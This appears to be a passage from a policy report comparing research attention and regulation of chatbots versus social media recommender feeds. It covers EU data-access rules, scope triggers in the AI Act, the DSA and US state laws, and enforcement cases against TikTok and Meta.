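More than two years after ChatGPT's launch, some of the best-funded AI researchers in the world had hardly studied emotional attachment to chatbots. If human-likeness attracted researchers, we would expect this to be one of their favourite subjects. Several studies of companion chatbots have appeared since March 2025, and psychologists at other universities may have published earlier ones.

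Staff numbers are less certain than paper counts. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that about 1,100 people work full time on AI safety, up from 400 in 2022. About 600 do technical work, and safety research on language models is one of the largest categories. The estimates for individual organisations are educated guesses based on team pages, LinkedIn and published work. One commenter noticed that the figures for past years rise with each revision, and suggested that the current one could be 50% to 100% too low.

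In 2019, Vendrov and Nixon guessed that fewer than 100 people worked on recommender alignment. The two guesses were made six years apart, and neither includes the many academics who study feeds without calling their work alignment, so the apparently large gap between them is hard to interpret. Headcounts also don't measure funding, which has to pay for computing and data as well as salaries.

### Research on feeds under other names

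Recommender systems have their own annual conference, which met for the 19th time in 2025. Social scientists run experiments on the political effects of feeds and publish some of them in journals as prominent as *Science*. Fairness researchers audit ad delivery, and psychologists study social media and wellbeing. Hardly any of this research carries the label "AI safety", so someone who searches for that label will miss nearly all of it. The subject as a whole is not neglected, though AI safety researchers mostly leave it to other fields.

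However, much of the research on recommenders is about how to predict users' choices rather than how the predictions affect users. In *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* (2025), the recommender researchers Said, Pera and Ekstrand criticise their own field for this. Their title refers to a 2011 blog post by Xavier Amatriain, who complained that researchers treated star ratings as evenly spaced, even though the step from one star to two may mean much more to a viewer than the step from four to five. Researchers now rely less on ratings and more on clicks, but Said and colleagues think they still make similar mistakes.

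The biggest of these is to judge new recommenders by old data. In a typical test, researchers hide some of the items a person chose and check whether the recommender ranks them highly. Suppose someone watched ten films and the researchers hide the last one, a thriller. A recommender that suggests the thriller scores a point, but one that suggests a documentary the person had never heard of and would have enjoyed more scores nothing. The test rewards predicting what people found without the new recommender, often with the help of an earlier one. It can't show whether a recommendation improved someone's life or changed their tastes.

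Many results are also fragile. Said and colleagues cite a review of evaluation research from 2017 to 2022, in which 32% of papers used a single measure of quality and over 70% used three or fewer. Different software packages can give different scores for the same algorithm, even with matching settings. Choices that papers rarely explain, such as how to sample the data, sometimes change the scores by more than the improvement a paper claims.

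Said and colleagues also report that reviewers have objected to studies of users because they didn't propose a better algorithm. The article is a polemic by three insiders, and it can't cover companies' unpublished experiments on real users. But if they are right, even specialists in recommenders do little research on how feeds affect people. These specialists already work on impersonal systems, so a preference for human-like machines can't be the reason.

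Some researchers are trying to build human values into recommenders. The NORMalize and RecSoGood workshops, held alongside the main conference, cover which values a system should serve and how to evaluate it against them. Others propose participatory design, in which users and creators help choose a recommender's goals and judge its results. Researchers can also evaluate a recommender's effects on each group separately. If a music service makes listeners slightly happier but halves the audience of new artists, a single average score could hide the loss.

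This work partly answers the Netflix engineer who asked how anyone would measure whether a recommender is aligned. But it needs real users, and most academics don't have a platform. POPROX, which Ekstrand helps to develop, and a similar project called Informfully let researchers test recommenders on people rather than old data. Said and colleagues say the field has not yet adopted such tools consistently.

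### Why chatbots are easier to study

A researcher can ask a chatbot the same question a thousand times, change one word and ask again. If the developer has released the model's weights (its trained parameters), the researcher can also keep an exact copy and examine its internals, and others can repeat the experiment years later. About 38% of Silva and Oduro's safety papers analysed the internals of models, which usually requires the weights.

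A feed is much harder to reproduce. Two people who open the same app at the same moment see different posts, because the ranking depends on what each of them did before. The supply of posts changes every minute, and the company can change the ranking without telling anyone. Even someone with a platform's code would need its users' histories and its stock of posts to reproduce a single feed.

But although outsiders can easily test a chatbot's model, they can't easily study how people use it. Strauss and colleagues point out that only the companies have full records of what people ask, how the products respond and what goes wrong. For example, an outsider can measure how a model answers a question about loneliness, but not how many lonely people return to it every night.

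Chatbot research includes many papers on benchmark tests and model internals, but few on real use. Access to data explains this pattern well. Human-likeness doesn't explain it, because a chatbot seems at least as human to a regular user as it does in a laboratory.

Access to social media data has worsened. According to Boutopoulou's *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (2026), Twitter, now X, withdrew its free research API (a channel through which one program requests data from another) in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, in 2024. Boutopoulou asks who will be able to check independently whether new protections for teenagers on Meta's apps work.

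These closures could help test the access explanation. If it is right, papers about X and Facebook should have become rarer relative to papers about Bluesky, a smaller network that *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) describes as having an open API. The test would have to account for changes in each network's popularity, which may also affect which networks researchers study.

### Ways to study a feed from outside

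Browser extensions let researchers record or reorder a feed without the company's help, as in the experiments by Gauthier, Piccardi, Stray and their colleagues. The extensions generally don't work inside phone apps, and they record only the posts that reach the user, so researchers can't see which posts the ranker left out.

With data donation, people download their own records from a platform and give researchers a copy. The records can go back years and include activity on phones, but the platform decides what goes into the file. People who donate may also differ from those who don't. For example, people embarrassed by what they watch have a reason to refuse, but a study of harmful content may need their records.

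Researchers can use dummy accounts instead of volunteers. They create accounts that behave identically except in one respect, and compare what the platform shows them. Suppose one account lingers on diet videos and another doesn't, and 35% of the videos they see are the same. Feeds vary even between identical accounts, so the researchers also run two accounts that behave the same way. If 60% of those accounts' videos are the same, lingering on diet videos probably explains the 25-percentage-point difference. Dummy accounts have no opinions or moods, so researchers can't use them to study how people react to a feed.

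Researchers who partner with a company can avoid most of these limits, because the company can change the real ranking on every device for a random group of users. But the company can also decide which questions to allow, as the independent observer of Meta's 2020 election project complained.

Some platforms offer APIs for approved researchers, but these may not return what users see. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) describes earlier studies that found such differences, and notes that platforms control which formats, account types and historical records they include. Researchers could check for gaps by recording volunteers' feeds with a browser extension and then requesting the same posts from the API.

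### Data access under Article 40

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal route to data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40 has separate rules for public and non-public data. Since 2023, researchers have been able to apply directly to each company for public data, such as visible posts. Each company runs its own procedure, and researchers report unexplained rejections and delays of weeks or months.

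For non-public data, they have to go through a regulator. This could include how a platform profiles its users, which posts it flags as harmful, or what it learned from its own experiments. Applications opened in October 2025 and work as follows:

1. The researchers apply to the regulator in their own country or in the country where the platform has its EU base.
2. They show that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure.
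3. They explain why they need these particular data to study a "systemic risk", such as harm to elections, fundamental rights or children.
4. The regulator in the platform's base country decides. If it approves the application, it sends the platform a formal request for the data.

Most of these decisions fall to one regulator, Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. Its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025) says the regulator was responsible for 15 of the 25 services covered at the time.

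Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) report in *If at first you don't succeed* that their team applied on the day the system opened. They wanted data from TikTok, including reports of harmful content and its internal guidelines for moderators, to study whether paid influencers and political livestreams had unfairly amplified candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied through the Dutch regulator, whose opinion turned out not to be binding. In February 2026 the Irish regulator rejected the application on five of seven points.

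Goanta and Iamnitchi had not proved they were eligible researchers, although they worked full time at universities. Their documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority. They had also not said enough about security, commercial independence, the choice of data or what they would publish. They blame themselves for much of this, and advise others to treat an application as a legal procedure and involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start. They also warn that researchers may be unable to share the data, which would make it hard for anyone else to check the results.

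Other applicants had not got any further. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). A day later, Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) reported that no researcher had yet obtained data. In September, nearly 11 months after applications opened, regulators had still not approved any, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026), Bruns's notes on a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS.

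Some of the delay is probably temporary, because the first applicants had to write their proposals before regulators had published much guidance. A more lasting problem is that researchers must specify the data they need without knowing what a platform has. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) warns that people denied broader access by platforms may not know enough to make a precise request. Platforms must publish catalogues of their data to help with this, but Bruns says these have so far been "highly superficial".

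The companies' own experiments may be the most valuable data on the list. With the formula used above for sample sizes, an experiment on 5,000 people has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of

√(4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 5,000) = 0.08 standard deviations.

A platform that tests a new ranking on a million users can detect an effect of about 0.006, which is 14 times smaller. Such tests usually measure clicks and time spent rather than opinions or wellbeing, so researchers would learn more from them about a feed's optimisation power than about its side effects. They might still learn some side effects, such as whether a ranking that makes people scroll for longer also makes them stay up later.

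Article 40 now also applies to ChatGPT, which the Commission added to its list of very large search engines in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Researchers can therefore request the kind of evidence that Strauss and colleagues found missing, such as data on whether people talk to ChatGPT for longer after an update makes it warmer. They could then compare a chatbot and a feed using each company's internal data. Companion apps with fewer than 45 million monthly users in the EU remain outside these rules, even if their users are far more attached to them.

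## What triggers a legal duty in AI and platform laws

A law's scope trigger is the property that brings a system under a legal duty. Scope triggers are better evidence of what lawmakers were targeting than the number of laws with "AI" in the title. Some recent laws apply to systems that behave like a person. Others apply based on how much computing went into training a model, how many people use a service, or what the system does.

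### Human-like features

California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, regulates companion chatbots. It defines these as AI systems that give "adaptive, human-like responses" in natural language and can meet a user's social needs, including by showing anthropomorphic features and sustaining a relationship over several conversations. Operators must tell people they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might otherwise be misled. They must also have a procedure for conversations about suicide and, at least every three hours, remind users they know to be minors to take a break.

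A product can sound human and still fall outside this California law. The law exempts customer-service bots, many video-game characters, and smart speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor produce replies likely to stir emotions. Even a speaker with a name and a lifelike voice can be exempt. The legislators seem to have worried more about products forming relationships with users than about how human they sound.

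An early version of the bill also regulated engagement directly, by requiring operators to take reasonable steps against giving users rewards at unpredictable intervals, a technique that keeps people coming back. The final law dropped this requirement but kept the duty to reveal that the chatbot is a machine, as the critics of human-likeness would predict, although this is only one bill.

New York's companion law has applied since 5 November 2025. It covers systems that "simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship" by remembering earlier conversations to personalise later ones, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. A system must do all three, so a chatbot that answers warmly but never asks how users feel would not be covered. Operators must have a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide, and must regularly remind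 people that they are not talking to a human.

In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules on anthropomorphic AI services. The draft covered services that imitate human personality, thinking and communication to interact emotionally with users. It would have required a reminder after two hours of continuous use, and a security assessment for any such service with a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The draft applied to services because they were human-like, and added duties for those with many users.

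The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has a broader trigger. Article 50 requires providers to make sure people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

The European Commission (2026) set four conditions in its guidelines on this duty. The product must be an AI system, its provider must intend it to interact, the interaction must be direct, and it must be with people. The guidelines cover companions, customer-service chatbots and coding agents, but exclude recommender systems, along with spam filters and automated translation.

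The duty's purpose explains this exclusion better than the four conditions do. The guidelines define interaction as a two-way exchange of information or actions with a "conversational or responsive character", and someone who lingers on cooking videos and then gets more of them has arguably had such an exchange with the feed. But the duty is meant to help people judge how far to trust a system's output and avoid relying on it too much, and nobody mistakes a list of videos for a person.

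Human-likeness matters more for the exception, which applies when the user is obviously interacting with a machine. A provider that wants to rely on it has to consider whether the voice sounds robotic or human and whether the chatbot's profile picture shows a person. The more human the system seems, the harder the exception is to claim. For AI companions, the Commission expects that one notice at the start will often not be enough, because users may form emotional attachments.

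A duty to disclose that a chatbot is AI protects people from being deceived about what they are talking to, which is valuable in itself, but it may do little to reduce the chatbot's influence on their opinions. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a chatbot that said it was AI changed people's opinions as much as one that claimed to be human.

### Compute and generality

Another part of the AI Act regulates models rather than the products that people see. It applies to general-purpose AI models, which must show "significant generality" and be able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. A developer can't easily tell from those words whether its own model qualifies, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer an indicative test with two parts:

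1. Training used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), the unit of training compute.
2. The model can generate language, as text or audio, or can turn text into images or video.

The Commission chose 10²³ because that is roughly the compute needed to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. Using a single compute threshold also means developers don't have to apply separate limits to model size and the amount of data. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for generality and capability, and may change the test.

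The Commission included language in the test because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. In the Commission's view, no other kind of output gives a model "such a wide range of capabilities". It also included image and video generators because they can produce such varied content, although they usually have a narrower range of uses.

The definition in the Act prevails over the test, so a model that passes the test is not general-purpose if it can do only a few things, and a model that fails is still general-purpose if it is unusually versatile. The guidelines are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

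Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers can be exempt from some of these duties. According to the European Commission's FAQ, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026, but providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

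The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can try to rebut the presumption. If that fails, the provider has to test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

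The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and an annex to the Act lists the number of users among the factors it should consider. The model must already be general-purpose, however, so one that only ranks posts would not be eligible no matter how many people it served.

Two American states have chosen a higher threshold. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenues above $500 million, which must publish a plan for assessing catastrophic risk and report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect on 1 January 2027, was amended to follow California's law more closely.

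Neither state made conversation part of the definition. SB 53 even requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from models that only their own staff use. A feed would be excluded partly because of the kind of harm involved. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A slow rise in loneliness or political hostility across millions of users would not qualify, whether a frontier model or a simple ranking formula caused it.

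Most published recommenders would also fall below the compute thresholds. The rough estimate above for Meta's background ad model was 3.6 × 10²⁰ operations, about 1/280 of the Commission's threshold and 1/280,000 of California's. Meta's larger ad model, GEM, may come much closer, but it was built to predict responses to ads, so a definition based on generality would probably exclude it whatever its size.

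### Reach and function

The strictest duties in the Digital Services Act, the main EU law on feeds, begin at 45 million monthly users in the EU, a threshold that Peers traces to a tenth of the EU's population. The Act's duties don't depend on how a system was trained. The first platforms had to comply in 2023.

Every year, the largest platforms must assess the systemic risks that arise from the design, functioning and use of their services, including illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, children, and users' physical and mental wellbeing. They must consider how their recommender and ad-selection systems contribute to each risk, take measures to reduce it, and pay for a yearly independent audit. They must also keep a public archive of ads and offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling, meaning automated analysis of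 a person's data to predict their behaviour or preferences.

In the Digital Services Act, "systemic risk" comes from services that a large part of the population uses, however simple their software. The AI Act uses the same term for risk from the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, and the number of users is secondary.

Counting users does not measure optimisation power either. Wikipedia is on the Commission's list of very large platforms, although it has no feed tuned to keep people reading. A social network would stay on the list if it switched to showing posts in order of time, and its duties would not grow if engineers doubled the effect of its ranking on how long people scroll. Optimisation power could affect the risk assessment, because a company with a stronger ranker should have more to report, but the company writes that assessment itself.

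The required alternative to a profiled feed may also be less effective than it seems. The experiment on X suggests that people may keep following accounts an algorithm introduced to them, so turning off profiling may not undo the ranking's earlier effects.

The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied since 10 October 2025, comes closer to regulating optimisation itself. It restricts "ad delivery techniques", which it defines as optimisation techniques that use personal data to increase an ad's circulation, reach or visibility. Companies may use personal data to target or deliver political ads online only if they collected the data from the person concerned and that person explicitly agreed to this use. Even then, they may not use profiling based on sensitive data, such as religion or political opinions. Meta and Google stopped carrying political ads in the EU rather than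 comply. The definition does not depend on human-likeness, so the rule applies equally to an automated ad auction and a chatbot that delivers political ads.

China has regulated recommender systems since 1 March 2022, several months before ChatGPT was released. Its rules cover five kinds of algorithm, including those that generate, personalise or rank content or filter search results, so they can apply to both a feed and a chatbot. Companies must let users turn off recommendations based on their personal characteristics, and must not design algorithms that lead people into addiction or excessive spending. Services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must register their algorithms with the state.

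Some US states regulate what they call addictive feeds. New York's SAFE for Kids Act, signed in June 2024, bars platforms from showing such feeds to minors without a parent's consent. The definition covers user-generated posts that a platform has "recommended, selected, or prioritized for display" using information about the user or the user's device. Posts from accounts that a child has chosen to follow are exempt if the platform doesn't use other personal data to rank them. The law takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general finalizes the rules she proposed in September 2025.

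California passed a similar law, SB 976, in 2024. Until the end of 2026 it protects only users a platform knows are minors, and from 1 January 2027 platforms must take reasonable steps to find out users' ages. In both states, using personal data to rank posts triggers the law. A feed that uses such data counts as addictive even if it hardly holds anyone's attention, but a feed for which an editor skilfully chooses the same sensational videos for everyone does not.

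The dates fit one of the rival explanations for the attention to chatbots, which is that lawmakers in several places had already regulated feeds. China's recommendation rules and the Digital Services Act both became law in 2022, before ChatGPT's launch that November, and the American laws on feeds came a year or more before those on companion chatbots. Counting only the bills of 2025 and 2026 could therefore give the false impression that lawmakers had overlooked feeds.

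### The amendment on recommender systems

The AI Act almost covered feeds more directly, through its list of high-risk uses. Providers of systems on this list, such as software that screens job applicants, have to meet detailed requirements before they put a system on the market. On 14 June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add the recommender systems of major social media platforms to the list. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a summary of its position, records 499 votes in favour of the whole package of amendments, 28 against and 93 abstentions.

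The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explained at the time that the addition applied only to social media platforms already classed as very large under the Digital Services Act. In Parliament's version, a listed system counted as high-risk only if it also posed a significant risk of harm. An accompanying recital, an explanatory passage before the articles of an EU law, cited the influence such platforms can have on public opinion, elections and online safety.

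Parliament used the same package to propose duties for the models behind generative products like ChatGPT. Its members wanted to regulate feeds and chatbots together about half a year after ChatGPT's launch, when excitement was at its height. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a machine that talks makes lawmakers ignore everything else.

Duties for general-purpose models became part of the final Act in 2024, but negotiators rejected the amendment on recommenders, according to MLex's *EU’s AI Act self-employment provisions raise social media scope-creep questions*. The Act doesn't explain the rejection. The most likely reason is that AI embedded in very large platforms is already subject to the risk-management rules of the Digital Services Act, as stated in *Recital 118*. Platforms that follow those rules are presumed to meet the corresponding duties in the AI Act, unless significant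 risks emerge that the Digital Services Act doesn't cover.

If overlap was the reason, the outcome is little evidence about human-likeness, because no equivalent law covered chatbots in 2023. But overlap does not fully explain the outcome, because the two sets of duties differ. The high-risk rules would have required platforms to document their ranking models, check the training data, and arrange for human oversight. The Digital Services Act covers the risks of the whole service and leaves most of these technical choices to the company. In its recital, Parliament treated the duties as complementary and argued that meeting the high-risk rules would help platforms comply with the Digital Services Act.

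Even if the amendment had survived, feeds would not yet have to comply, because in 2026 the EU postponed the duties for listed high-risk uses from August of that year to 2 December 2027.

MLex reported that recommenders could return to the high-risk list through the provisions on self-employment. The high-risk category for employment includes access to self-employment, and someone who makes a living from videos depends on a ranking system for an audience. It is an open question whether that makes the ranking system a tool for controlling access to work.

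The employment category also includes systems intended to place targeted job advertisements, the kind of ad delivery in which Ali and colleagues found large imbalances. A company could argue that its ranker is intended for ads of every kind, and the rule's scope may depend on whether regulators agree.

### Influence on behaviour

Parliament's other addition about elections did survive, so the high-risk list includes AI systems intended to influence the outcome of a vote or how people vote, if people are directly exposed to the output. A campaign chatbot like those in Lin and colleagues' experiments would probably qualify. X's feed probably would not, even if it moves opinions to the right, because the rule depends on what a system is intended to do, and the political shift may be a side effect of optimising for engagement.

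Article 5 of the Act doesn't have this limit. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of distorting people's behaviour. Four things must come together:

1. The system uses a technique of this kind.
2. The technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision.
3. They therefore make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
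4. That decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The third condition resembles the definition of optimisation power, since both compare what happened with what would have happened without the system. This provision comes closest, of those described here, to making influence the trigger. It covers feeds and ad systems as well as chatbots, because the Act defines AI systems to include software that produces recommendations.

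A regulator would find it difficult to prove the four conditions against a feed. Even a well-run experiment, such as the one on X's feed, shows only an average effect on a group and does not identify a decision that a particular person would not otherwise have made. The regulator would also have to show that ordering posts by predicted engagement is a manipulative technique. The case would be easier against companion apps that make users feel guilty for saying goodbye, because the message itself is evidence of the technique, but the regulator would still need to show significant harm.

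Advertisers have some additional protection because, under *Recital 29*, common and legitimate commercial practices, for example in advertising, should not in themselves count as harmful manipulation if they comply with the law. *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, dates the Article 5 bans to 2 February 2025 and notes that each case needs its own assessment.

### The 2026 amendments

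In July 2026 the European Union gave the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, exclusive responsibility for enforcing the AI Act on AI systems that are very large platforms or search engines, or that are built into one. Among its reasons, the amending regulation cites the reach of these services and their "potential to cause complex and large societal harms". This reasoning resembles that of critics who think feeds are neglected.

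The change does not create new duties for recommender systems. Assessing such a system still starts with the risk assessment, risk reduction and audit required by the Digital Services Act. The AI Office can investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards, but if the system has no high-risk use and doesn't converse with users, the main rule left for the Office to enforce is the ban on manipulation.

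Regulators may use information they obtained under the Digital Services Act to enforce the AI Act, or the reverse, only if the company agrees. Without that agreement, officials who suspect a feed of illegal manipulation could be unable to use an auditor's finding about it under the Digital Services Act, unless they obtain the evidence again with their powers under the AI Act.

### One ranking model and one chatbot

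Two hypothetical models illustrate how these triggers work together. Each was trained using 10²⁴ FLOP, has 100 million monthly users in the EU, and was developed by the company that operates it. The first ranks posts and ads on a social network and produces only scores. The second is a chatbot trained on a broad range of text.

The chatbot's model and the ranker were both trained with ten times the compute in the Commission's indicative test for general-purpose models, but only the chatbot's model generates language. It is also versatile, so it counts as a general-purpose model and the ranker doesn't. Both used a tenth of the compute at which the Act presumes systemic risk. The Commission could still designate the chatbot's model as having systemic risk if it judged the model's capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and it could consider the chatbot's 100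 million users when deciding.

Under the Digital Services Act, the social network is plainly a very large platform. The chatbot is harder to classify because the Act's strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines, and a program that writes its own answers is not obviously either. The precedent is ChatGPT, which the European Commission designated as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, with extra duties due by January 2027 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*).

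Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU. In many conversations ChatGPT never searches the web, and it is unclear whether the duties cover these. The DSA requires companies to assess systems "related" to the designated service, and Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case that this includes the chat function. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between Search and Platform*, go further, arguing that ChatGPT is a hybrid of a search engine and a platform, partly because it stores what users enter and the custom versions they create.

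If the Commission counts only people who use the search function, the chatbot in this example will reach the threshold when 45% of its users use that function. The table assumes that neither company has a use on the high-risk list, except where it mentions one.

| EU rule | Trigger | Ranking model | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: ban on manipulation | Harmful effect on decisions | Applies | Applies |
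| AI Act: disclosure and marking | Direct interaction, or generated content | None | Tell users it is AI and mark its output so that software can detect it |
| AI Act: general-purpose models | Generality | None | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data |
| AI Act: systemic risk | Most advanced capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | Cannot apply | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports, but only if designated |
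| AI Act: high-risk uses | Intended use | Only for a listed use, such as targeting job ads | Only for a listed use, such as influencing votes |
| Digital Services Act: largest services | 45 million monthly users of a platform or search engine | Risk assessment, risk reduction, yearly audit, feed without profiling, ad archive | Much the same if 45 million people use its search function, otherwise uncertain |
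| Political advertising rules | Personal data used to target or deliver political ads | Explicit consent, if it carries such ads | Explicit consent, if it carries such ads |

More kinds of rule apply to the chatbot, but the social network has heavier duties concerning harm from its ranker. If fewer than 45 million people use the chatbot's search function and the Commission hasn't designated its model, neither Act clearly requires the company to assess whether long conversations damage users' mental health. The social network has to assess its own risks to users' mental health every year and pay an auditor to check its work. In this case, the company with the impersonal system has the heavier duties, contrary to what the human-likeness theory predicts.

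If both services shrink to 10 million users, the social network loses its duties as a very large platform but keeps some lighter ones, such as explaining the main factors in its ranking. The chatbot keeps all its duties as a general-purpose model. If training compute rises to 10²⁶ FLOP instead, the Act presumes that the chatbot's model poses systemic risk, while the ranker's duties stay the same. EU law therefore places more duties on feeds as they gain users, and on chatbots mainly as their models take more compute to train.

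Scrutiny increases with scale in both cases, which counts against the claim that more powerful systems get no more of it. But user numbers and compute are poor measures of optimisation power, because a company could make either product much better at holding attention without crossing any threshold in the table.

### Does "can generate language" mean "seems human"?

Under the Commission's test for general-purpose models, if two models have the same compute but only one generates language, the duties apply only to that one. Akbulut and colleagues observe that language is itself a human-like cue, so the test could be a way of regulating models that resemble people.

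The Commission's own examples, however, show that a model can pass the indicative test and still not count as general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks. Its guidelines describe nine kinds of model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, and only one, which learned from a broad range of text, is likely to be general-purpose. Of the eight that are normally out of scope, four can generate language in some form and so pass the test. They transcribe speech, read text aloud, write songs with lyrics, or make sound effects that include snatches of talk.

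The test excludes a model that reads text aloud, even though it can sound exactly like a person. That exclusion would be odd if human-likeness were the concern. The Commission counts computer code as text, so a model that writes software can meet the test even if it has no name, voice or small talk. Image and video generators can also meet it, although they don't converse.

The test also applies to models that the public never interacts with. A company can count as placing a model on the market if it uses the model internally for a process essential to a service it provides to others. Suppose a social network trains a general language model and uses it only to judge which posts are hostile before the feed ranks them. The company would have to document the model and publish a summary of its training data, as it would for a chatbot.

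So the phrase stands for generality, at least in the Commission's reasoning. Generality and conversation are hard to separate in practice, because nearly every product built to talk with people about anything runs on a general-purpose model. Someone who compared only consumer products would find that this part of the Act applies to conversational products and usually not to feeds, and could easily conclude that the conversational manner is the reason. In the earlier model of scrutiny, leaving out general capability (*G*) would make human-likeness (*H*) look like the trigger.

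The AI Act's rules for models depend on generality, so they are of little use against the ranker behind a feed, which is narrow by design but can still influence many people. Feeds are therefore regulated mostly under the Digital Services Act. Its stricter rules don't apply to a feed with fewer than 45 million users in the EU, however strongly it affects the people who use it.

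## What regulators, courts and outside evaluators have done

Officials can leave a legal duty unenforced for years, so enforcement shows where they put their effort more clearly than the text of a law does. If scrutiny follows human-likeness, chatbots should face the largest penalties and the closest inspection. So far, a social media company has agreed to pay the largest sums, but outsiders inspect language models more closely than social media feeds.

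### European cases against feeds

The European Commission has told TikTok three times in 2026 that it appears to be breaking the Digital Services Act. The February findings concerned addictive design, including infinite scroll, autoplay and personalised recommendations, and the July findings concerned the protection of minors (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). The findings of 6 November are about the recommender system itself. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the Commission objects that the more a user interacts with one type of video, the more of it the feed recommends, even when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image.

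*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that, according to officials, EU regulators had never before directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based ranking, and the officials knew of no similar action elsewhere. They may be right about feeds, but the US Justice Department had already challenged an ad-ranking system. In June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's launch, it brought and settled a case about who saw Meta's housing ads, which was partly about the software that chose the viewers. Meta changed its ad delivery and paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act.

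The Commission accuses TikTok of not properly assessing the risks of its ranking and not doing enough to reduce them. The Commission therefore doesn't have to prove that the feed made any particular person ill, which would be very hard. Martin reports that TikTok had named some of these risks in its own assessments but investigators thought it had not analysed them properly.

Regulators want TikTok to change what its feed optimises for, by no longer relying on viewing time and giving more weight to preferences that users state explicitly (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). It is uncertain whether this would make people feel better. Stray and colleagues found no improvement in wellbeing when they altered feeds on three other platforms, although they did not test this change or study teenagers.

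TikTok calls the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and can respond before the Commission makes a final decision. The maximum fine is 6% of annual turnover. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for a turnover of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would make the maximum about $11 billion (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

In December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X for misleading "verified" badges, an inadequate archive of ads and obstacles to researchers who wanted public data. The fine had little to do with ranking. On the same day the Commission accepted TikTok's binding promises to improve its ad archive. These cases help outsiders examine ads but don't limit how well the software can target them. In January 2026 the Commission extended its older investigation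 of X to cover the risks of the recommender system, including the switch to a ranker based on Grok.

### Trials and settlements in the United States

American plaintiffs usually sue over features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, partly to try to avoid a dispute over Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. The law protects platforms from liability for what their users post, but appeals courts disagree about whether it also protects the choice of which posts to recommend. In August 2024 the Third Circuit let a mother sue TikTok for recommending a "blackout challenge" video to her ten-year-old daughter, who died. In February 2025 the Fourth Circuit threw out a claim that Facebook's ranking had radicalised a mass murderer.

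The first of the Los Angeles cases to reach a jury ended in March 2026, when jurors found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million (Claims Journal, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression*, 2026). Two more teenagers were due to go to trial in the autumn, but TikTok, YouTube and Meta settled with both. Snap then also settled (CBS News, *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial*). Thousands of other cases are pending.

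State governments have won much larger sums. In New Mexico, a jury found thousands of violations in March, which led to a $375 million penalty, and in August the judge added $567 million to address harms to young people. ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026) reports that the judge also ordered warnings on the platforms, restrictions on AI chatbots and a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18. In October a New Mexico judge imposed a further $25 billion penalty, which Meta says it will appeal. That penalty concerned misleading statements about privacy and hate speech, so it shouldn't count as a penalty for the way Meta ranks posts.

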